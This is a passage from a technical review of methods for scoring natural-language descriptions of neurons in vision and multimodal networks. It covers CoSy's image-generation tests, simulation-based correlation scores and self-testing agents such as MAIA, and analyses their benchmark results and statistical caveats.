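Image generators do worst with abstract descriptions, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge. MILAN often produces such descriptions, including "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". With the default prompt, SDXL has to generate a "realistic photo of a close up of white areas". The image must show some white object, perhaps a wall or a plate, and the neuron's response will depend partly on that object. A low score could therefore result from either a poor description or a poor image.

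*LINE* shows this happening in a scene network. For one neuron, the program tried "flat surface" and "weighted axis" before choosing "weightlifting". Its prompts also specify a camera angle and a type of lighting to vary the images, and for very abstract concepts these details often affected the picture more than the concept did. The neuron's average activation was 0.11 for "flat surface" and 0.16 for "weighted axis", compared with 1.46 for "weightlifting". The low activations are poor evidence that the first two descriptions are wrong, though they may well be. Looking at the pictures would reveal the problem, but few people will check 50 images for every description in a benchmark.

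Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable to people, so difficulty drawing an abstract description is partly due to the description's quality. This is fair for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which would be as uninformative to a human reader as they are to SDXL. It is much less convincing for "white areas", which has a clear meaning even if no single picture represents it well, since a crowd worker could easily pick out the photographs that contain large white areas. Kopf and colleagues also suggest using more specialised generators, which could help with unusual subjects such as medical images.

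The reply is even weaker for neurons in early layers, which mostly respond to colours, edges and textures. A person can easily picture "a dark diagonal line rising to the right", but to test that description fairly, SDXL would have to draw the line at the correct angle and leave out other strong edges. The close-up prompt helps little here because it works best with objects.

Research on the brain suggests that generated images can still work for some low-level neurons. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, described 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, two visual areas of the macaque brain. V1 is the earlier area, and many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. They tested the descriptions on "digital twins", networks trained to predict how each neuron responds to an image. A language model wrote the descriptions from captions of the 15 images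 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest, and Imagen 4.0 generated new images from them. In both areas, these images drove more than 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random photographs did so for about 10%.

However, Lad and colleagues rotated, resized and shifted the images to suit each neuron's preferred angle, scale and position before measuring the responses. CoSy makes no such adjustment, so a correct description of an edge detector could get a low score because SDXL drew the edges at the wrong angle. Adding the adjustment would solve that problem, but it would also let a description score well even if it gave the wrong angle or none at all.

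The same study partly supports the reply. Lad and colleagues also described what suppresses each neuron. Images made from those descriptions pushed 97.6% of the V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56% of the V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that some low-level features may be difficult to express in language. If so, a low score for a description of such a feature would be fair, because the description would be of little use to a human reader either.

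Poor scores in early layers can also come from poor descriptions. Kopf and colleagues show several neurons from the second layer of ResNet18 that seem to detect simple patterns, but the four methods they tested mostly described them as detecting more complex things. A better image generator wouldn't correct those descriptions, and it might not lower their scores either, because pictures of a complex object can contain the simple pattern. For a neuron that detects white, "polar bear" could outscore "white areas" because SDXL reliably draws polar bears, which are white.

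## What CoSy found when it compared description methods

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had each been tested by its own developers in a different way. In 2024, Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to give all three the same test. They say in their conference slides that description methods can now "be ranked against each other". The results support part of such a ranking. These results cover methods from 2022 and 2023, and newer methods have since scored higher.

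### Three methods on six networks

Four of the networks were trained on ImageNet: ResNet18, ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and DINO ViT-S/8, a transformer trained without labels. The other two, DenseNet161 and a second ResNet50, were trained on Places365. Kopf and colleagues randomly picked 50 neurons from a late layer of each network, usually the second-to-last.

The methods based their descriptions on 50,000 images from each network's training data. CLIP-Dissect chose from the 20,000 most common English words plus the dataset's own labels. INVERT had to answer with a single dataset label, and MILAN wrote its own phrases. These are the averages over the 50 neurons, with standard deviations:

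| Network | AUC, MILAN | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | AUC, INVERT | MAD, MILAN | MAD, CLIP-Dissect | MAD, INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 ± 0.23 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 1.35 | 3.85 ± 1.88 | 3.23 ± 1.72 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 ± 0.23 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.06 | −0.08 ± 0.72 | 4.98 ± 2.57 | 4.62 ± 2.26 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.76 | 1.29 ± 1.01 | 1.67 ± 0.82 |
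| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 ± 0.21 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 0.37 ± 0.91 | 4.59 ± 2.62 | 2.70 ± 3.48 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 ± 0.28 | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 0.85 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 1.30 | 2.52 ± 2.33 | 2.21 ± 1.95 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.11 ± 1.67 | 3.73 ± 2.39 | 3.54 ± 1.99 |

MILAN comes last on every network by both measures. INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but its average over all six is 0.88, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 0.89, because it did much worse on DINO.

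### Where AUC and MAD disagree

On three networks (DenseNet161 and both ResNet50s), INVERT has the higher AUC and CLIP-Dissect the higher MAD. To see how this can happen, suppose all 50 images of one description activate a neuron at 2 standard deviations above the control average. If the control activations follow a bell curve, the AUC is about 0.98 and the MAD is 2. For a second description, 45 images reach 5 standard deviations and the other five match the control average. Because of those five, the second description has a lower AUC, 0.95, but its MAD is higher, at 4.5.

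The methods' objectives may explain these differences. CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 images that activate a neuron most, which favours words for things that activate it very strongly. INVERT looks for a label whose images reliably activate the neuron more than other images do, regardless of the margin.

But the gaps on these three networks are too small to need an explanation. The standard deviations in the table describe how much scores vary from neuron to neuron. Dividing by √50, or about 7, gives the uncertainty of each average. For the Places365 ResNet50, INVERT leads by 0.02 in AUC, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.02. None of the AUC or MAD gaps between CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on these three networks is clearly larger than its standard error. (A neuron-by-neuron comparison might be more decisive, since all the methods described the same neurons.)

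The formula for MAD doesn't seem to matter much either. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Kopf and colleagues covered four of the six networks and didn't divide by the controls' standard deviation. CLIP-Dissect's lead on the Places365 ResNet50 was only 1.05 to 1.04, but the methods ranked in the same order as in the later version on all four networks.

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT differ clearly only on the two transformers, and the better method is different for each. AUC and MAD agree on which one is better in both cases. INVERT leads on ViT-B/16 by 0.11 in AUC, about three standard errors, and CLIP-Dissect leads on DINO by 0.22, more than five standard errors. One possible reason for CLIP-Dissect's lead on DINO is that DINO never learned the ImageNet classes, so its neurons may correspond less closely to the only labels INVERT could use.

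### Four example neurons

Kopf and colleagues also show descriptions of four individual neurons, with FALCON as a fourth method. For neuron 221, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect returned the same description, which scored well on both measures. Their agreement is some extra evidence for the description, because INVERT relies on human labels and CLIP-Dissect on CLIP. However, the two methods searched the same images, and both had the dataset's labels on their lists of candidate descriptions, so a concept missing from the images could mislead both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent methods. The neuron also can't help rank the two methods, since CoSy gives the same text the same score.

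For neurons 155 and 459, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect gave descriptions of things that look alike, and both again scored well. The weaker methods had AUCs of 0.5 or less.

Neuron 260 is harder because all four descriptions are quite different. In cases like this, Kopf and colleagues found that the activations for FALCON's and MILAN's descriptions often overlapped with or even matched the control activations. When they match, AUC is about 0.5 and MAD about 0, so images of the supposed concept activate the neuron no more than arbitrary photographs do. That is a good reason to reject a description, as long as the images show what it describes.

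Two different descriptions that both score well are harder to judge, because both may be partly right. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. CoSy would probably give high scores to both "dog face" and "cupcake" for this neuron, but the scores would not show that each description leaves out half of what the neuron responds to.

### From the output layer back to the first

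In a second experiment, Kopf and colleagues compared layers within ResNet18. Most of this network's layers form four blocks, which they call layers 1 to 4, counting from the input. They took 50 random neurons from each block and 50 from the output layer. They again included FALCON, but could apply it only to layers 2 to 4.

Every method scored lower in layers closer to the input, and the drop was clearer in MAD than in AUC. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect still scored fairly high throughout, while MILAN and FALCON had AUCs around 0.5. In the first version of the paper, Kopf and colleagues reported that FALCON scored lowest, with AUCs below 0.5. They concluded that description methods are most useful in the last layers, where networks learn high-level concepts.

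The decline is difficult to interpret, because even perfect descriptions could produce one. Take a neuron that is fully active on a share p of all images and silent on the rest, and a description whose images all activate it fully. Its MAD is then

(1 − p) / √( p × (1 − p) ) = √( (1 − p) / p )

The ceiling is about 10 for a neuron active on 1% of images and only 1 for a neuron active on half of them. AUC has a similar ceiling if the activations vary a little. The generated images then produce higher activations than all the inactive controls but only about half of the active ones, so the AUC is 0.995 for the first neuron and 0.75 for the second. Neurons near the input probably have lower ceilings because they respond to features such as colours and edges, which appear in far more photographs than dog breeds do.

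The decline may therefore come partly from the measures and partly from the image generator, which renders simple patterns poorly. Overly complex descriptions of simple detectors probably contribute too. The experiment can't separate these causes. Comparing methods within one layer is safer, because the highest attainable score is the same for every method.

### INVERT's advantages and its handicap

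Three of CoSy's six authors, Kopf, Bykov and Höhne, had also developed INVERT. INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC, which is also one of CoSy's two measures. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the AUC results in INVERT's favour. The overlap is less direct than grading a method by its own search score, because INVERT computes AUC on labelled photographs and CoSy computes it on generated images. On DINO, INVERT had a much lower AUC than CLIP-Dissect, even though INVERT optimises AUC.

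Kopf and colleagues also limited INVERT to one label per neuron, although its main feature is combining labels with AND, OR and NOT. Longer formulas would fit the labelled photographs at least as well, but they might not have raised the CoSy scores. It isn't obvious how SDXL should draw "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck", and image generators don't reliably leave out whatever follows a NOT. Kopf and colleagues had also shown that CoSy works for single class names. The restriction may therefore have helped INVERT as much as it hurt it, and the results apply only to INVERT with single labels.

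For a comparison by people with no stake in either method, there is *LINE*, whose authors ran both on 100 neurons per network as baselines for their own method. Four of their networks match ones in the 2024 benchmark. The last two columns give the correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimates of how well the label fits each image:

| Network | AUC 2024, CLIP-Dissect | AUC 2024, INVERT | AUC in *LINE*, CLIP-Dissect | AUC in *LINE*, INVERT | Correlation, CLIP-Dissect | Correlation, INVERT |
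|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

All eight AUCs are lower than in 2024. INVERT's fell by 0.10 on both ViT-B/16 and the Places365 ResNet50, which is too much to explain by the random choice of neurons, so something else in the set-up must have differed, perhaps the methods' settings. CLIP-Dissect now leads on ResNet18, the Places365 ResNet50, and a Places365 ResNet18 that the 2024 benchmark did not include (0.89 to 0.80). The two methods tie at 0.76 on DINOv3, a later network that, like DINO, learns without labels, so CLIP-Dissect's big lead on DINO may not extend to similar networks.

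The correlations give yet another order, with INVERT ahead on the three ImageNet networks and CLIP-Dissect ahead on Places365. INVERT's lead on ViT-B/16 looks like the most stable result, since it appears in both CoSy runs and in the correlations. But CLIP-Dissect scored higher than INVERT when Oikarinen and colleagues used crowd ratings on a ViT-B/16. These results don't justify calling either method better in general.

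These objections apply much less to INVERT's and CLIP-Dissect's leads over MILAN. CLIP-Dissect beat MILAN by at least 0.25 in AUC on every network, although it doesn't optimise AUC and its developers had no part in CoSy. INVERT also beat MILAN on MAD on every network.

### FALCON without its filters

FALCON normally skips neurons with too few strongly activating images, and it also requires a CLIP similarity above 0.8. With these filters on, Kopf and colleagues found that FALCON would describe only 7 of the 128 neurons in layer 2 of ResNet18, 5 of the 256 in layer 3 and 15 of the 512 in layer 4. Skipping at least 94% of each layer would have left too few neurons for a random sample of 50, so Kopf and colleagues set both thresholds to zero for the main comparison.

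FALCON's low scores in the main comparison therefore come mostly from neurons that its developers never meant it to describe. The scores still matter to someone who needs a description of every neuron in a layer, but they do not fairly test the descriptions FALCON would normally give.

Kopf and colleagues also compared all the methods on the 27 neurons that passed the filters. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect again had high MADs, and FALCON and MILAN had lower ones. So the filters alone don't explain FALCON's lower MAD, although the sample is small. If MAD varies between neurons with a standard deviation of about 2, as it often does in the main benchmark, an average over the five neurons in layer 3 has a standard error of about 0.9.

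CoSy puts both FALCON and MILAN in the lower group, but crowd workers in FALCON's own study strongly preferred it to MILAN. These results are hard to reconcile, though they don't strictly conflict, because the workers never compared FALCON with CLIP-Dissect or INVERT. They show that a method can win easily against weak competitors and still do poorly on another test.

### Whether MILAN or the image generator failed

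Kopf and colleagues describe MILAN's results as close to random guessing, which fits ViT-B/16 and DenseNet161. But on ResNet18, DINO and the Places365 ResNet50, MILAN's average AUC is about three standard errors or more above 0.5, so its descriptions for those networks contain some information about the neurons, even if not much.

In the first version of their paper, Kopf and colleagues called MILAN's low scores "somewhat expected" because MILAN works with convolutional neurons. It describes highlighted regions of images, but most neurons in the benchmark give a single number per image, with no map of where the activation came from. This can't be the whole explanation, because MILAN also scored poorly on layers 1 to 4 of ResNet18, which are convolutional and have activation maps.

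The more serious objection is that SDXL can't draw MILAN's abstract phrases well. Kopf and colleagues think that this probably contributed a lot to the low scores. A rough calculation shows how much it would have to contribute. Suppose that a share q of MILAN's descriptions can't be drawn and get an AUC of 0.5 whether or not they are right, and that the rest are as good as CLIP-Dissect's. On ResNet18, MILAN's average would then be

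0.5 × q + 0.93 × (1 − q)

To bring this down to the observed 0.61, q would have to be 0.74. The same calculation gives q = 0.64 for the Places365 ResNet50 and q = 0.89 for ViT-B/16. Abstract phrases are common in MILAN's output, but they seem unlikely to make up two thirds or more of it on every network. For the ImageNet ResNet50, no value of q can explain MILAN's AUC of 0.44, because it is below 0.5. To produce an AUC that low, images of undrawable phrases would have to activate the neurons less than ordinary photographs do. This is possible if, for instance, SDXL draws a blank wall for "white areas".

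The generator probably accounts for some, but not all, of MILAN's deficit. Human ratings don't depend on a generator, and in Bai and colleagues' study they also put CLIP-Dissect ahead of MILAN on both networks, though by less than half a point on a five-point scale. CLIP-Dissect's lead is well supported, unlike the claim that MILAN's descriptions are close to random.

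## Predicting activations from the description

CoSy uses only pictures of what a description names, so it can't penalise "dog face" for leaving out cupcakes. Simulation tests the description over a range of inputs. Given the description and a new input, a model called the simulator predicts how strongly the neuron will respond. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If the description omits cupcakes, the predictions will be too low on pictures of cupcakes, which lowers the correlation.

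### The origin in language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation for neurons that respond to text. They showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that most activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller language model, and asked it to explain what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of 5 to 10 new excerpts.

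Most neurons do not activate on most text, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues also computed a top-and-random score, in which half of the excerpts activate the neuron strongly and half are random. This makes a small sample informative, but it can hide faults in a description, as the NeuronEval tests later showed.

The scores were low even with this sampling. Neurons in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.147, according to Bau Lab's summary of the work, *Automated Interpretability*. A high score also did not guarantee an accurate explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether each neuron activates on all texts about the concept in its GPT-4 explanation and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

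### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, brought simulation to vision networks and introduced a method that describes a neuron's whole range of activations. To measure how much the strongest activations matter, they first switched off each neuron of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 15 images that activate a neuron most, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top 100, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5%, the top tenth for 31% and the top half for 77%. Strongly activating images each matter several times more than an average image, but they are too few to account for most of the neuron's effect.

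Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

1. SigLIP estimates the probability P(c | x) that image x shows concept c, for about 8,400 class names, Broden labels and common nouns.
2. A regression on 70% of the probing images looks for a small set of weights that make the sum of these probabilities match the neuron's activations.
3. A search shortens the result. In each round it tries the ten concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that helps most. It stops at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation on another 10% of the images by more than 0.02.

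The description itself then states how to predict an activation:

s(x) = w₁ × P(c₁ | x) + w₂ × P(c₂ | x) + …

These predictions form the concept vector. A description from another method counts as a single concept with a weight of 1. The weight doesn't matter in that case, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation.

Oikarinen and Weng compute the correlation on the remaining 20% of the images, or 10,000 images for ImageNet. They can use so many because SigLIP has to process each image only once, however many descriptions they test. Because the images are a random sample, this corresponds to the hardest setting of Bills and colleagues, which used only random excerpts.

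A second, larger SigLIP model acts as the simulator. Oikarinen and Weng argue that the simulator should differ from the model that chose the description, because two copies of one model would share the same misunderstandings. They also want its predictions to agree with human judgement, so they convert its similarity scores into probabilities with

P(c | x) = σ(a × (similarity of c and x + b))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They choose a and b so that the probabilities fit ImageNet's labels as well as possible.

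### A neuron for skiing and dogs

Neuron 136 in the last block of the ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect described only its strongest activations.

With invented numbers, suppose that a dataset has 1,000 images, of which 20 show skiing and 100 show dogs, with no overlap. The neuron's activation is 4 on the skiing images, 2 on the dogs and 0 on everything else. If the simulator recognises both concepts perfectly, the correlations are:

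| Description | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ski | 0.66 |
| dog | 0.72 |
| ski + dog | 0.95 |
| 4 × ski + 2 × dog | 1 |

The 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly all show skiing, so someone who looked only at those would choose "ski" and reject "dog". Over the whole dataset, "dog" scores slightly higher because it accounts for many moderate activations. Naming both concepts matters much more than weighting them correctly.

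Sums of concepts predict some neurons' activations poorly. For the neuron that activates on grass near animals, "grass + animal" would wrongly predict a moderate activation for an empty lawn. The formula "grass AND animal" avoids this, but it treats activations as yes-or-no. Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums because they preserve differences in strength and are much faster to search for.

### One concept against several

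They compared Linear Explanations with methods that return a single description. One version used SigLIP and another used only the dataset's own labels. These are the average correlations for all neurons in the second-to-last layer (for the transformers, in the last block):

| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, dataset labels | Linear, SigLIP | Concepts per neuron, SigLIP |
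|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | – | – | 0.230 | 0.433 | 0.497 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 | 1.5 |

Linear Explanations with SigLIP scores at least about twice as high as CLIP-Dissect on every network. The gain comes partly from naming several concepts and partly from choosing them differently. On ViT-B/16, Linear Explanations later reached 0.297 with one concept, so a better choice of single concept probably accounts for around 0.12 of the lead over CLIP-Dissect on that network, and the extra concepts for only around 0.05.

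The extra concepts may well matter more on the ResNet-50, where descriptions are longer. In a simpler version without the search, going from four concepts to five still raised the average from 0.355 to 0.377.

Linear Explanations benefits from a score that matches its own objective, as Network Dissection does under IoU, but it is tested on separate images, so fitting chance patterns does not raise its score.

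Even the best descriptions leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.377 corresponds to predictions that account for about 14% of the variance in the activations. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activations with rescaled predictions and measured how much the network's loss changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with their average:

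ablation score = 1 − (change with predictions) / (change with the average)

Perfect predictions would score 1, and always predicting the average would score 0. On the ResNet-50, Linear Explanations with SigLIP scored 0.073, and the best single-description method scored 0.022.

### Predicting where a neuron responds

An image-level simulator doesn't predict where in the image a neuron responds. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) predicts an activation for each small patch of an image. The paper studies LLaVA 1.5, a language model that also takes images as input, and sorts the model's neurons by whether they respond mainly to image patches, to words or to both.

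GPT-4o described each neuron from five of its 20 strongest samples, each an image with a text. Xu and colleagues made the active patches more visible than the rest to show GPT-4o which ones they were. But GPT-4o could not locate patches precisely enough to predict their activations from the description, so Xu and colleagues used Grounded SAM 2 for images, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names. Patches inside the outline get a prediction of 1 and the others 0. GPT-4o still made the predictions for words.

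They scored 800 neurons of each kind on five other samples from the top 20. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write descriptions from random samples, and they repeated everything with a second model, InternVL 2.5:

| Neurons that respond to | LLaVA, top samples | LLaVA, random samples | InternVL, top samples | InternVL, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
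| Words | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that top samples produce more accurate descriptions. The evidence is much stronger for words than for image patches, where descriptions from random samples did almost as well. The random samples may have been informative enough, or the score for patches may barely depend on the description.

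The scores also can't show whether a description predicts which images activate a neuron, because all the test images came from the top 20. They measure only whether the description picks out the right parts of images that already activate the neuron strongly. Even a perfect outline would rarely score 1, because the predictions use one value for the whole outlined object, while real activations vary within it.

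Xu and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing real and predicted activations by eye for a few neurons. The image-patch neurons they show have scores between 0.31 and 0.66, far above the average of 0.160, so these examples are weak evidence of how well the simulator works on a typical neuron.

### Predicting from captions

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turned images into text so that a language model could do the whole job. They scored features of sparse autoencoders instead of ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that re-expresses another network's activations as a combination of many features, ideally with only a few active at a time. Each feature has an activation for every part of an image, so the same kind of score applies. The procedure is as follows:

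1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5 write a caption for each square, describing its textures, shapes and colours.
2. Take five of the ten images that activate the feature most. Show the captions and activations, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, to Gemma, a language model, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Show the same model the captions for the other five strongest images and five random ones. It predicts the activation of each of the 160 squares from its own description.
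4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Gemma receives no images. It described one feature as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. Most features scored much lower. Chiaburu and colleagues tested three kinds of autoencoder on three networks and three datasets, with up to 200 features in each of the 27 combinations. The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

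In one check on one of these combinations, they randomly shuffled the captions. The average fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on the captions' descriptions of each square. This doesn't show that the captions are detailed enough. A feature for a particular curve of a beak would still score badly if every caption just mentioned "a bird's head".

They also tried six Gemma models on the same setup. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 0.20. The two 4-billion models averaged 0.23 and 0.33, one of the 12-billion models averaged 0.35, and the largest, with 26 billion, averaged 0.33. The features were the same for every model, so these differences come entirely from the language model that wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. Scores didn't improve beyond 12 billion parameters, which suggests that a larger model alone won't raise them much.

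Chiaburu and colleagues then asked people to do both of Gemma's tasks with the actual images. Each of the 16 participants whose answers they kept described two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted activations on a three-point scale. Gemma scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Gemma and the participants tended to do well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62, but this figure comes from 14 images and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Both features also have familiar subjects, so the results can't show whether captions work for less obvious ones.

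The feature was inactive everywhere in another six survey images, and Gemma correctly predicted all zeros for four of them. The correlation score is undefined when either the real or the predicted activations are constant. Chiaburu and colleagues leave a feature or neuron out of the average if all its real and predicted activations are zero. This rarely matters for the autoencoder features, but it removed 181 of the ordinary neurons in an early layer of DINOv2. Since they had kept at most 200 neurons before this step, the reported average of 0.30 for that layer comes from at most 19.

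### Yes-or-no predictions

Predicting graded activations takes a lot of computation, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed less computationally intensive ways to score descriptions of language-model features. One simplification is to ask only whether an input fits the description. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) did this for features in the language part of LLaVA-More, a model that answers questions about images.

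GPT-4o-mini wrote one sentence about each feature from up to five strongly activating image-text pairs. It then labelled a mix of other strongly activating pairs and random ones, giving each pair a 1 if it fitted the sentence and a 0 if not. The score is the F1 of these labels. A feature described as responding to the direction things face scored 0.8, and one described as responding to "top of" relations scored 0.7. Naghashyar and colleagues give no average over all features.

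These figures are less impressive than a correlation of the same size would be. If half of the samples are strongly activating, a model that answers 1 every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The random samples were also general questions about images, few of which would be about the position of objects, so a vague description such as "questions about where things are" might separate the two groups almost as well as "top of".

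Adding heat maps of the model's attention typically raised F1 by about 0.2. Naghashyar and colleagues regard this as an improvement in interpretability. But GPT-4o-mini received the heat maps both when it wrote the description and when it judged the samples, so the gain may come partly from an easier test.

An experiment that doesn't use F1 provides better evidence for the descriptions. Removing a feature associated with "above" lowered the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on questions about that relation, but by only 0.1 on general questions. Naghashyar and colleagues describe their F1 as a lightweight proxy for confidence in a description, which seems fair.

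### Separating a bad description from a bad simulator

Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes of a low score. The neuron may have no simple explanation, the description may be poor, or the simulator may be poor. They believe the neurons account for much of the problem, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

In the skiing and dogs example, suppose the simulator recognises only half of the skiing images and half of the dogs, and makes no other mistakes. The perfect description, "4 × ski + 2 × dog", then scores 0.69 instead of 1, which is lower than "dog" alone scored with a perfect simulator. The order of the descriptions doesn't change, because "dog" now scores 0.49 and "ski" 0.47. Errors that affect every description about equally are therefore tolerable for ranking methods, but not for deciding whether a neuron is interpretable.

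Simulator errors that depend on a description's wording do more harm. Linear Explanations with dataset labels sometimes uses "leporid", a category that includes rabbits. Oikarinen and Weng note that a simulator may have trouble with such a term, so an accurate description can score lower than one that says "rabbit".

A simulator can also favour descriptions from a related model. To test this, they replaced the SigLIP simulator with a CLIP model and scored the descriptions again:

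| Network | Simulator | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, dataset labels | Linear, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SigLIP | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.173 | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| ResNet-18 | SigLIP | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| ResNet-18 | CLIP | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.315 |

All the scores fell, but the order of the methods stayed the same. The SigLIP version of Linear Explanations lost the most, and its lead over the version with dataset labels shrank by half on the ResNet-50 and by two thirds on the ResNet-18. Much of that lead therefore seems to have come from using related models for the description and the test. CLIP-Dissect, which relies on CLIP, lost the least. Chiaburu and colleagues used the same Gemma model to write each description and to make the predictions from it.

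Some units score high enough that the simulator is unlikely to be the only reason others score low. With SigLIP as the simulator, some neurons in the vision transformers had correlations above 0.9. In the language-model work, Bills and colleagues adjusted combinations of neurons in layer 10 to make them easier to predict, and these combinations averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. But the units that score well may simply be those whose concepts the simulator handles best.

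Low scores are hardest to interpret in early layers. On the ResNet-50, the average score for Linear Explanations with SigLIP drops from 0.377 in the last block to 0.218 in the second. Oikarinen and Weng think this is partly because the neurons are harder to describe and partly because their simulator can't predict activations at particular positions. Captioning each square addresses the position problem, but Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the captions can carry over to the description and then to the predictions, so a low score can't be attributed to the feature alone.

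Comparing the simulator's judgements with people's labels for the same images and description would check the simulator directly. Oikarinen and Weng come closest by fitting SigLIP's probabilities to ImageNet's labels. But those labels cover mostly objects and animals, so the fit is no evidence that SigLIP can recognise "darkness", which appears in one of their descriptions.

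## Description methods that test and revise their own output

The procedures so far all score a finished description. Some description methods now test their labels before finalizing them, automating what a researcher who doubted a label would do. They find or generate images that should activate the neuron if the label is right, check whether those images do, and revise the label if they don't. This lets them catch mistakes they would miss by looking once at the images that activate the neuron most strongly. The drawback is that the final evaluation may closely resemble a test the method already used to choose its descriptions.

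### MAIA's experiments

Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which is built on GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images. GPT-4V writes a short program, a computer runs it on the neuron, and GPT-4V uses the results to revise its hypotheses and write the next program. The programs can call on several tools:

- One finds the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most and highlights the active regions.
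- Another generates images from a prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5.
- An image editor called InstructPix2Pix changes part of a generated image, for example by replacing a bowtie with a plain shirt.
- A second copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the current hypotheses, describes images or summarises what they have in common.

MAIA often starts with real images, then generates new ones to test hypotheses drawn from them. It can also edit an image to compare two versions that differ in only one respect, such as a horse with and without antelope horns. A photo collection is unlikely to contain such a pair. The process ends when GPT-4V's output indicates that its hypotheses are settled.

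MAIA's instructions tell GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only if the new images activate the neuron more than earlier ones did. They also ask it to list every concept the neuron responds to, but the update rule could easily make it miss a second concept that activates the neuron only moderately. InstructPix2Pix, one of MAIA's tools, sometimes fails to remove an object or changes the wrong one, so an experiment can fail even when the hypothesis is correct. Shaham and colleagues also observed confirmation bias and conclusions based on very few images, and they say that MAIA still needs human supervision.

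The experiments are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that, for the human-rating study, they cost about $65 for 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 ViT-B/16 neurons, using the newer GPT-4o. These figures include second attempts for roughly 10 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 ViT-B/16 neurons whose first run produced no description.

### Testing MAIA on new images

To evaluate the descriptions, Shaham and colleagues had GPT-4 predict which new images would activate each neuron:

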